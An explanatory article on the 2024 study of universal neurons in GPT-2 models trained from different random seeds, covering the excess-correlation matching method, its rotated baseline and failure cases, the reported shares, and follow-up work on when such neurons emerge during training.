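# Universal neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds

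## Neurons, random seeds and the question of whether models learn the same parts

Universal neurons are neurons in a language model that reappear, activating on the same text, when someone retrains the model from a different random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that about 1 to 5 percent of neurons in GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019, are universal in this sense. They also found that a person can usually describe what such a neuron responds to.

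The finding belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. This work is slow, so it matters whether results from one model carry over to others. If separately trained models learn the same parts, researchers could hope to compile what Gurnee and colleagues, following a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and others, call a periodic table of neural circuits, and use it to help explain new models. If every training run produces different parts, it makes little sense to spend months studying the details of one model by hand, and automated tools aimed at higher-level representations seem more worthwhile. Olah's essay presented universality as a speculative claim, and Gurnee and colleagues used the idea to search for interpretable neurons by looking for those that recur across models.

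### Inside a GPT-2 block

GPT-2 takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that each later layer reads from and adds to. These layers are arranged in blocks, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which works on each position separately. After the final block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

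The neurons are in the MLP layers. Given a vector $\mathbf{x}$, which is the residual stream at one position after a normalizing step, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

In GPT-2 small, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, the function $\sigma$ transforms each of those, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back down to 768. A neuron is one of the 3,072 coordinates in the middle, read after $\sigma$. It helps to write the same formula as a sum over neurons:

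$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}} + \sum_j \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_{\text{in}}^j)\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$$

Neuron $j$ has an input weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j$ (row $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$), a bias $b_{\text{in}}^j$, and an output weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^j$ (column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$). The dot product of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^j$ and $\mathbf{x}$ measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in the neuron's input direction, and the bias raises or lowers the threshold for activation. Their sum is the pre-activation, and applying $\sigma$ to it gives the activation, which sets how much of the output vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. One can therefore study a neuron by looking at the text that activates it or at the effect of its output vector on later layers and on the prediction.

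The function $\sigma$ in these models is GELU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GELU leaves large positive pre-activations almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Between these extremes, the output dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17. A neuron whose pre-activation is usually well below zero therefore has an output near zero most of the time.

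Studying single neurons makes sense largely because GELU acts on each one separately. Without GELU, the two matrices would reduce to a single matrix, and any invertible mixture of the 3,072 coordinates would work as well as the original set. With GELU, mixing the neurons before the nonlinearity generally changes the output. Interpretability researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning a set of directions that the architecture singles out. This gives some reason to hope that individual neurons are meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee it.

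### What a random seed changes

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well. The random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, most importantly the starting weights. Training with a different seed produces a different set of final weights, even if everything else stays the same.

Neuron 17 in one run then need not correspond to neuron 17 in the other. Suppose someone takes a finished layer and swaps neuron 17 with neuron 2,000, moving the input vector, the bias and the output vector together. The sum above now has the same terms in a different order, so the layer's output is the same for every input. In matrix form, with $\mathbf{P}$ a matrix that reorders coordinates,

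$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{P}^T\,\sigma(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{P}\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}})$$

This holds because $\sigma$ acts on every coordinate in the same way, so reordering the coordinates before it has the same effect as reordering them after it, and $\mathbf{P}^T$ undoes the reordering. A layer of 3,072 neurons therefore has 3,072! arrangements that all compute the same function. Training does not favor any of them, so which neuron ends up in which role depends on the random starting weights. To compare two runs, we have to search the second model for a match to each neuron in the first, and there may not be one.

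### Features, and why a partner may be missing

Gurnee and colleagues follow Olah's essay in using "feature" to mean a direction in a network's activation space that represents some property of the input, such as the text being in French or the previous token being a comma. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Interpretability researchers have known for years that many neurons are polysemantic.

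The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature with a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. This works as long as few of the features that share a neuron are present at once. A model can have both dedicated neurons and superposition. In an earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 features from the activations of a few neurons at a time, in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through sparse combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature of the context.

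Because of superposition, a search for matching neurons can miss features that two models share. If a feature has its own neuron in both models, those two neurons will activate on the same tokens and the search will find them. If each model spreads the feature over several neurons, the mixture will probably differ from run to run, so two models could represent exactly the same features without having any matching neurons. Superposition is also why Gurnee and colleagues expected the neurons that do match to be monosemantic more often than the rest. They reasoned that a feature important enough to get its own neuron in one run would probably get one in the next.

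### Four things "universal" can mean

Gurnee and colleagues separate four senses in which two networks might be alike, and note that each is a matter of degree.

- *Functional* universality concerns what goes in and what comes out. Two language models have it to the extent that they make the same next-token predictions.
- *Algorithmic* universality concerns the steps in between, for instance whether a transformer that learns to sort strings always arrives at the same sorting algorithm.
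- *Representational* universality concerns the information a network holds. An example is whether every network represents a token's absolute position in the context.
- *Implementation* universality concerns individual components, such as whether each model has a neuron that specializes in French text.

The study tests implementation universality at the level of single neurons. A pair of matching neurons is also a small case of functional universality, because the two subnetworks that end in those neurons compute the same output.

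Models can be similar in one of these senses but not another. Earlier work, mostly on vision models, found networks that learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but different basis vectors within them, which is roughly representational similarity without implementation similarity. Even functional agreement is incomplete when only the seed differs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the next-token probabilities of such models diverge. They used the PolyPythias, a collection that van der Wal and colleagues (2025) built by training nine new seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, while the models were predicting little more than overall word frequencies, their predictions became more alike. The predictions then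 diverged sharply as the models began to use context, and started to converge again after about 2,000 steps. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended about as far from one another as they had been at the start, even though their predictions had steadily improved. Agreement was highest on frequent tokens and function words.

GPT-2 small and medium are near the top of that size range. The outputs of models like these still differ somewhat across seeds, so their neurons were never likely to correspond perfectly.

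### Why change only the seed

Researchers can measure universality across models that differ in size, architecture, optimizer, the amount, order or content of their training data, or other ways. Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and dataset fixed and varied only the seed, which they assumed was the smallest change available. They wanted the most favorable conditions for finding matches, so that the result could serve as a rough upper bound. If few neurons recur under a new seed, even fewer should recur when the data or architecture changes too.

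That reasoning is fair for changes added to a new seed. It doesn't cover scale, because two large models might resemble each other more than two small ones do, as Fehlauer and colleagues' results on predictions suggest. A new seed also isn't always a small change. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight training runs that used the same recipe and differed only in starting weights and data order. Five converged, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

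### The models

The GPT-2 models in the study are replications that Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models trained in a project called Mistral, unrelated to the French company. The project released five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models (Stanford CRFM, 2021), each trained from a different seed for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the private web corpus that OpenAI used. Some early runs crashed when values in the attention layers overflowed 16-bit arithmetic, so the team changed the attention computation. They warned that many of the runs that converged might still have "structural flaws", so some of the difference between seeds may reflect how smoothly each run went.

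Gurnee and colleagues added Pythia-160M as a supporting comparison. It has the same number and width of layers as GPT-2 small, but it was trained on different data and encodes position differently.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 1,024 | 768 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Neurons in total | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
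| Parameters | 124 million | 355 million | 160 million |
| Training data | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Dropout rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The parameter counts for GPT-2 here are Stanford's. Gurnee and colleagues list 160 million and 410 million, which are the sizes of the corresponding Pythia models. The mismatch probably comes from double-counting the matrix that GPT-2 uses both to embed and to unembed tokens, which gives about 163 million and 406 million. The neuron counts are the same either way.

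It is unclear whether changing the seed also changed the order of the training text. Gurnee and colleagues call their subject "initialization universality" and list data order as a separate variable, which suggests that only the starting weights differed. Stanford's release post mentions different seeds but gives no further detail about them. The sample settings in Stanford CRFM's *Configuration* page have one entry for the random seed and none for data order. Stanford built its code on the training library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as Stanford CRFM's *Differences between Mistral and Hugging Face* explains. In the Hugging Face forum thread *If I specify the set_seed in the trainer utility*, a user quotes the company's documentation as saying that data sampling follows the main seed unless the programmer sets another. A reply in a second thread, *Does masked language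 model training script does random shuffle on the dataset?*, states that the library always shuffles training data.

Each of the ten models was probably trained on OpenWebText in a different order, although the software library may have worked differently in 2021. The seed would normally also control dropout, which sets a random tenth of certain values to zero at each training step. The study therefore most likely measured which neurons recur when the starting weights, data order and dropout all vary. The share of neurons that recur could be somewhat higher if only the starting weights varied.

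### Two precedents

Other researchers had looked for the same neuron in two networks before Gurnee and colleagues did. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared neurons across separately trained image classifiers to find out whether the networks had learned the same representations. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues ranked the neurons of translation models by how strongly each one correlated with a neuron in another model, reasoning that whatever several models learn independently is likely to matter.

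## How two neurons are judged to match: excess correlation

Like both of these precedents, Gurnee and colleagues compare neurons by their activations on the same text, so they don't have to guess beforehand what a neuron responds to. For each neuron in model a, they search each of four other models, b to e, for the neuron whose activations most closely track its own, then combine the four results into one score.

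### Correlating activations

The text is 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large public collection that includes medical abstracts and other material unlike the average web page. It is split into contexts of 512 tokens, about 195,000 in all, and both models run on the same contexts. The GPT-2 models share a tokenizer, so every activation in one model has a counterpart in the other for the same token in the same context.

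They then drop padding (filler that brings short texts up to full length), newlines, and the beginning-of-sequence token that marks the start of a context. They don't give a reason, but such tokens could distort the result. One beginning-of-sequence token per context makes up about 0.2 percent of positions. If two otherwise unrelated neurons both jumped on this token to 30 times their usual spread, they would correlate at about 0.64.

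For neuron $i$ in model a and neuron $j$ in model $m$, the measure is the Pearson correlation over the remaining tokens:

$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $v^i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on a token, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The result is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

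Li and colleagues chose correlation for their image classifiers because it ignores scale. A neuron with half the activation and twice the output weights of another can do nearly the same job, so a difference in scale shouldn't prevent a match. But correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so they repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reveals about the other's, whether or not the relation is linear. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

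For each neuron in model a, Gurnee and colleagues keep only the highest correlation with any neuron in a second model. They search every layer, whereas Li and colleagues compared units only within the same layer. For two GPT-2 medium models, this means computing 98,304 × 98,304 correlations, about 9.7 billion, and keeping 98,304 of them. They then repeat the search for each of the other models.

Excess correlation is calculated without the neurons' output vectors. Two neurons with identical activations on every token would have a correlation of 1 even if they pushed their models' predictions in different directions.

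### Running totals instead of stored activations

Storing the activations of two GPT-2 medium models over 100 million tokens would take about 36 tebibytes (a tebibyte is $2^{40}$ bytes) at two bytes per value. The models have 2 × 98,304 neurons, which over $10^8$ tokens gives about $2 \times 10^{13}$ values, or 39 trillion bytes. At four bytes per value, the precision Gurnee and colleagues list for GPT-2, the total would be 72 tebibytes. They use the wrong unit and report 36 petabytes, which is about a thousand times too high. The later journal version of their paper repeats the error.

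That is still an awkward amount of data, but there is no need to store it. Write $x_t$ and $y_t$ for the activations of two neurons on token $t$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for their means over $n$ tokens. The correlation can then take this form:

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}$$

Everything on the right is a total or a mean, so a program can update it while processing the text, without going back to individual tokens. Suppose one neuron has activations 0, 0, 3, 1 on four tokens and another has 0, 0, 2, 2. Both means are 1, the squares add up to 10 and 8, and the products add up to 8. The correlation is $(8 - 4)/(\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{4})$, or about 0.82.

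For a pair of models, the program keeps a mean and a sum of squares for every neuron, plus a matrix with the sum of products for every pair of neurons across the two models. After each batch of text, it updates these numbers and discards the activations. For GPT-2 medium, the matrix takes about 39 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, roughly a thousandth of the space needed to store the activations at two bytes each.

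The method reduces storage but not computation. It does one multiplication per token for each of the 9.7 billion neuron pairs, so comparing two models takes about $10^{18}$ multiplications. Gurnee and colleagues give this amount of computation as one reason larger models are hard to study this way, and suggest that future work compare neurons only between adjacent layers.

### The rotated baseline

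The best of 98,304 correlations will be above zero for practically any neuron, so the maximum means little without something to compare it with. Sampling noise isn't the main reason. Even if each context counted as only one independent observation, the correlation between two unrelated neurons would typically be off by about 0.002, and the largest of 98,304 such errors would be around 0.01. (The noise is greater for neurons that activate on very few tokens.)

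The larger problem is that the two models are similar, since both process the same text and will track broad properties such as the position in the context or the kind of document. A neuron that partly reflects one of these properties will correlate with much of the other model's activity, whether or not it has a counterpart there. To show that neurons recur, a study must show that they match individual neurons in the other model better than they match arbitrary combinations of its neurons.

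Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeat the search with random mixtures in place of the neurons. Let $\mathbf{V}$ be the activation matrix for one layer of model $m$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They multiply it by a square matrix $\mathbf{R}$ of random Gaussian entries, so each row of $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{V}$ is a random mixture of all the neurons in that layer. They do this for each layer, correlate the original neuron in model a with every mixture, and keep the highest value. There are as many mixtures as there were neurons, so the baseline also accounts for the size of the search.

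Gurnee and colleagues call this an approximate rotation. The rows of an exact rotation are perpendicular and have length one. Random Gaussian rows in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and their length doesn't matter because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

The correlation between neuron $i$ and a mixture with weights $r_k$ is

$$\frac{\sum_k r_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(v^i, v^k)}{\sigma_i\;\mathrm{sd}\!\left(\sum_k r_k v^k\right)}$$

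where $k$ runs over the neurons in the layer, Cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. Two extreme cases show how the baseline behaves. In one, neuron $i$ has a perfect copy in a layer of 4,096 neurons that are uncorrelated and equally variable. The copy makes up only a tiny part of any mixture, so a maximum correlation of 1 falls to a baseline of about 0.06. In the other, most of the activity in the layer follows a single signal, such as position in the context, and so does neuron $i$. Almost every mixture then contains that signal as well, and the baseline comes out nearly as high as the maximum.

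The baseline therefore controls for agreement that would exist even if single neurons had no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, as an example of a representation whose individual coordinates have no such status. If MLP layers were like this, a random mixture of neurons would match as well as a single neuron, and the difference between the maximum correlation and the baseline would be close to zero.

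Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, ran a more gradual version of the test on image classifiers trained from different seeds. They rotated one network's activations step by step, from its own neurons to a random basis, and at each step measured how well they could pair its units with the other network's. The match was best before any rotation and became steadily worse as the rotation increased. The same happened with networks that differed in architecture or training data.

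Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, got a less favorable result from a different comparison, in which they paired the neurons of separately trained image networks one to one. The match hardly improved as the networks became wider, and at all but the narrowest widths two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. In another experiment, they rotated a layer of a trained network, froze it, and retrained the layers after it. Those layers couldn't undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layer had never been trained. The neuron basis clearly affected how well these networks performed, but separate training runs didn't converge on the same basis.

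These results are compatible, because neurons can match better than random mixtures and still match worse than neurons in untrained networks. A high excess correlation shows only that the neurons match better than random mixtures. The comparison with untrained networks is probably less of a concern for language models, because *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found very few matches between untrained models under a related matching rule.

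### Excess correlation

The score for neuron $i$ is its maximum correlation minus its rotated baseline, averaged over the other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{(C_b - B_b) + (C_c - B_c) + (C_d - B_d) + (C_e - B_e)}{4}$$

For each model $m$, $C_m = \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any neuron in that model, and $B_m$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any of the random mixtures that replace those neurons. A neuron is universal if $\varrho_i$ is greater than 0.5. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

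| | b | c | d | e | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Rotated baseline | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The neuron passes with an excess correlation of 0.55, even though the difference for model e is below 0.5. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, use the same quantities but don't average them across models. They compare the reference model with each of the others separately and get a set of universal neurons for each comparison. This neuron would therefore count as universal with respect to b, c and d but not e.

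Averaging can hide the lack of a match in one model. For example, a neuron with maxima of 0.95 in three models and 0.20 in the fourth, and a baseline of 0.20 throughout, would score 0.56. One of the rankings that Bau and colleagues used for translation models would reveal this, because it scores a neuron by its best match in the other model where that match is weakest. Such cases seem to be uncommon in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues report that the highest and lowest of the four maxima differ by only 0.105 on average among its universal neurons.

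The cutoff is a convention, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. When Nandan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.4, the share of universal neurons roughly doubled.

Subtracting the baseline also excludes any neuron whose baseline is above 0.5, however good its match, because a correlation can't exceed 1. For example, a neuron with a maximum correlation of 0.97 and a baseline of 0.52 has an excess of 0.45, which is below the 0.5 threshold. The neurons most at risk are those that follow a strong signal running through a whole layer. The rule probably favors neurons that rarely fire, because random mixtures follow them poorly.

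Two pairs of neurons can also have the same excess correlation when one pair matches more closely than the other. An excess of 0.55 may come from a correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.25, or from a correlation of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.05. One neuron accounts for 64 percent of the other's variance in the first case and 36 percent in the second, because that share is the square of the correlation.

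### Four hard cases

The following examples are hypothetical. Most use simplified neurons whose activation is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). A false positive is a pair that passes even though the neurons differ in some important way, and a false negative is a pair that fails even though the neurons really do correspond.

**A shared trigger and different extra ones.** Suppose two neurons both activate on the same 1 percent of tokens, and each also activates on another 0.1 percent that has nothing to do with the first trigger or with the other neuron's extra one. Each neuron is on for 1.1 percent of tokens, and both are on together for 1 percent, so

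$$\rho = \frac{0.01 - 0.011^2}{0.011 \times 0.989} \approx 0.91$$

The pair would pass easily with any ordinary baseline. Even if each neuron had five unrelated extra triggers of this size, the correlation would still be 0.66. A trigger's strength matters as well as its frequency. If each neuron has only one extra trigger, but it activates the neuron three times as strongly as the shared trigger does, the correlation drops to 0.52.

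This is a false positive for anyone who takes a match to mean that the two neurons respond to all the same things, or that each responds to only one thing. It also weakens Gurnee and colleagues' argument for expecting universal neurons to be monosemantic, which is that two polysemantic neurons are extremely unlikely to end up with the same set of many unrelated features. That is plausible, but two neurons can be highly correlated if they share only the feature that accounts for most of the variance.

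Suppose a neuron in model a activates on 1 percent of tokens, and two neurons in model b each activate on a different half of them. The neuron in model a correlates with each of the two at just over 0.70. It would pass with a baseline of 0.15 and fail with the baseline of 0.25 from the example above. If model b divides the feature among three neurons, the best correlation is 0.58. With four it is 0.50, which fails with any baseline above zero. Such a failure would be a false negative, since both models represent the feature. The correlation is lower because the neurons in model b divide up the tokens. If two neurons were instead both active on all of the tokens at half strength, each would correlate perfectly with the neuron in model a.

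Li and colleagues anticipated this problem. They imagined one network using six filters to represent human faces and another using five, so that at least one filter would have no good partner. They also tried predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. The prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second.

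Translation models show signs of the same thing. When Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by their best single match in another model, the top neurons tended to track position in the sentence. When they ranked neurons by how well all of another model's neurons together could predict them, the top neurons identified the current word. Bau and colleagues concluded that models often distribute information about the current word over several neurons. A search for single matches will tend to miss such information.

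Khosla and Williams's soft matching lets a unit split its match among several partners, but it wouldn't help here because the best soft matching between two networks with the same number of units is normally a one-to-one pairing.

**Opposite signs.** If a neuron in model b is off exactly when a neuron in model a is on, their correlation is −1. The two carry the same information, but the score uses the highest signed correlation, so the pair is another false negative. Bau and colleagues avoided this by using absolute values. In an English–Arabic model, one neuron responded to verb tense, and its strongest correlations with neurons in the three English–French models were −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48, all of which a signed maximum would have missed.

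The loss is probably much smaller in GPT-2. Bau and colleagues studied recurrent networks, where a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and reversing its sign makes no difference if the weights that use it change sign too. GELU lacks this symmetry because its output never falls below about −0.17. The mirror image of a neuron that is on for 1 percent of tokens would have to be on for the other 99 percent. Two neurons that are each on for a separate 1 percent correlate at only −0.01, so two rarely firing neurons can hardly be opposites. The signed maximum therefore mostly misses neurons that are active much of the time.

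**Several neurons with the same partner.** The definition allows two neurons in model a to choose the same neuron in model b. Li and colleagues call this kind of assignment a semi-matching, a graph-theory term, whereas in a matching each unit has its own partner. Suppose model a has ten near-identical neurons for some word and model b has one. The search finds ten universal neurons if it starts from model a, but only one if it starts from model b. The ten aren't false positives if the question is which neurons have a counterpart in model b, but counting them as ten shared features would be wrong.

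Khosla and Williams give an extreme example with two networks of three units each and a third of six. The two small networks have nothing in common, but every unit in both has a perfect match in the large one. On a score that averages each unit's best match, both small networks are therefore identical to the large one but unrelated to each other.

Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of assignment mostly agreed for the best-matched units in their first layer, which suggests that crowding isn't always a problem, though GPT-2 may be more prone to it. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons looked like duplicates, including 105 that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token. That result is odd because they left that token out of the correlations. But when they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few literal duplicates. One explanation they consider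 is that these neurons agree on common features and differ on rarer ones.

A stricter rule accepts a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match, as in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) and the later work by Dravid and colleagues. This rule would match only one of the ten neurons in the example, even though all ten respond to the same word.

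## How many neurons match, when they appear in training, and what removing them does

With the cutoff at 0.5, Gurnee and colleagues find 1,253 universal neurons among the 98,304 in GPT-2 medium, or about one in 78. The share is almost the same in Pythia-160M and more than three times as high in GPT-2 small.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
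| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 465 | 1.26% |

Gurnee and colleagues publish a count only for GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons. The other two counts are calculated from the percentages they report. Their percentage for medium, 1.23, doesn't match their count, because 1.23 percent of the model's 98,304 neurons is about 1,209, which is 44 fewer. Both figures appear in the January 2024 preprint and the June 2024 journal version. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

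GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, although it has only three-eighths as many neurons in total. Gurnee and colleagues call this surprising and leave open whether model size is the reason.

Each count could also be somewhat different if the search used model b as the reference instead of model a.

### How much depends on the cutoff

Since no principled cutoff exists, the journal version adds a plot of the share of neurons above every possible cutoff for all three models. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the full distributions of maximum, baseline and excess correlation. These are almost identical for GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M but differ for GPT-2 small, so its higher share does not result from the choice of 0.5 as the cutoff.

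Nandan and colleagues counted universal neurons in GPT-2 small at three cutoffs for excess correlation. At 300,000 training steps, 11.33 percent of neurons were above 0.4, 5.71 percent were above 0.5, and 2.41 percent were above 0.6. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore removes about half of the universal neurons, and raising it again to 0.6 removes about 58 percent of those left.

These numbers show no clear gap between universal neurons and the rest. "Universal" seems to name the upper end of a continuous range, so the headline figure of 1 to 5 percent depends heavily on the cutoff. A stricter or looser cutoff could have given 2 percent or 11 percent for the same small model. The broader finding that most neurons are not universal would still hold, because nearly nine out of ten fail even at a cutoff of 0.4.

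### The same neurons match in every model

A neuron could miss the cutoff because it has no counterpart in any of the four other models, or because it has a good counterpart in one of them and none in the rest. The second pattern would suggest that each training run draws its neurons from a large common pool, so comparing more runs would keep turning up new matches.

A neuron generally matches about equally well in each of the four other models. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by taking each neuron's maximum correlation in each of those models and subtracting the lowest from the highest. In GPT-2 medium the gap averages 0.049 over all neurons, compared with 0.105 for universal neurons. The larger gap among universal neurons is probably not a concern, because a neuron whose correlations never exceed 0.3 has little room to vary.

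The averages alone don't rule out a few hundred neurons that recur in some runs and not in others. If 98 percent of neurons had a gap of 0.04 and the other 2 percent had a gap of 0.5, the mean would still be only 0.049, and those 2 percent would outnumber the universal neurons. However, Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the highest maximum against the lowest for every neuron and saw relatively little variation, so a group of that size is unlikely.

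### Partners sit at similar depth

The search covers every layer of the other model, so the best partner of a neuron in layer 3 could be in layer 20. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, so if depth made no difference, only about 4 percent of its neurons would have their best partner in the same layer. For each layer of model a, Gurnee and colleagues computed how its neurons' best partners are distributed over the layers of the other models, and found them concentrated at similar depths.

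They call this depth specialization and take it as evidence that neurons perform computations specific to their depth. That fits a common picture of language models in which early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases and late layers prepare the prediction. But the result covers all neurons, most of which have no close counterpart. A weak best match can be at the same depth merely because layers at that depth carry similar broad signals. Depth matching is therefore evidence that the models are organized similarly from input to output, but it adds little evidence that individual neurons recur.

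It does support their proposal to compare only adjacent layers in larger models. Comparing each of the 24 layers in GPT-2 medium with only the layer at the same depth and its immediate neighbors would cover 70 pairs of layers instead of 576, about an eighth of the work. This search would miss any neuron whose counterpart is more than one layer away.

### When universal neurons appear

Gurnee and colleagues studied finished models, while Nandan and colleagues studied when universal neurons arise during training. They used the checkpoints, or copies saved during training, that the Stanford project released for the same five GPT-2 small models. They measured correlations on 5 million tokens from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts, a twentieth as much text as Gurnee and colleagues used.

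Their study exists in two versions. The first uses checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps and applies the cutoff to each pair of models separately. The revised version, from November 2025, uses five evenly spaced checkpoints from 80,000 to 400,000 steps and returns to the 2024 rule of averaging excess correlation over all four pairs. The later design is better because it reaches the end of training and uses the same definition as the 2024 study. In that version, the share of universal neurons is under 5 percent at 80,000 steps and is higher at 400,000.

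The first version gives the shares at each cutoff:

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the growth in the share of matching neurons happens in the first 100,000 training steps. At a cutoff of 0.5, the share at 100,000 steps is 83 percent of the share at 300,000, and at the other two cutoffs it is 83 to 85 percent. The next 100,000 steps add 0.82 percentage points, and the 100,000 after that add 0.15.

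Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. Most of them are present a quarter of the way through training, but neither version has a checkpoint from before 80,000 steps, so the data can't show whether the neurons formed in the first thousand steps or gradually over 80,000. The predictions that Fehlauer and colleagues tracked had already diverged and begun to reconverge within the first few thousand steps. If neurons follow a similar course, the most interesting period comes long before the first checkpoint.

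The versions also differ on where the increase happens. The first reports that it is most notable in deeper layers, but doesn't break down its published shares by layer. The revised version places it in earlier layers. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the versions use different checkpoints and counting rules, but the claim about deeper layers should be repeated only with the correction.

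Differences in measurement could explain why the share of universal neurons is 5.71 percent at 300,000 steps but only 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small, as measured by Gurnee and colleagues. A loss of universal neurons toward the end of training is an unlikely explanation, because the share has risen by step 400,000 in the revised version. Applying the cutoff to each pair separately should raise the share a little, because more neurons lie just below 0.5 than just above it, so variation between pairs moves more of them above the cutoff than below it. A smaller sample of text makes the correlations of rarely active neurons noisier, and taking a maximum favors upward errors. The first version also doesn't mention leaving out newlines and beginning-of-sequence tokens, which could move the result either way.

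### Whether they stay universal

A steady share could hide a great deal of turnover, with neurons passing the cutoff at one checkpoint and failing at the next. Nandan and colleagues therefore measured persistence, the probability that a neuron universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one:

$$P_{\text{persist}} = P(\text{universal at } t_2 \mid \text{universal at } t_1)$$

Tracking a neuron through training does not require matching it between checkpoints, because it keeps its place in the weight matrices. For example, neuron 17 at 200,000 steps is the same unit as neuron 17 at 100,000 steps, with updated weights.

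More than 80 percent of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint. The share was above 90 percent in the last two of the twelve layers, lowest from about the third layer to the sixth, and higher again in the earliest layers. A larger share stayed universal from 200,000 to 300,000 training steps than from 100,000 to 200,000, and the share was slightly lower over the full span from 100,000 to 300,000 than over either half.

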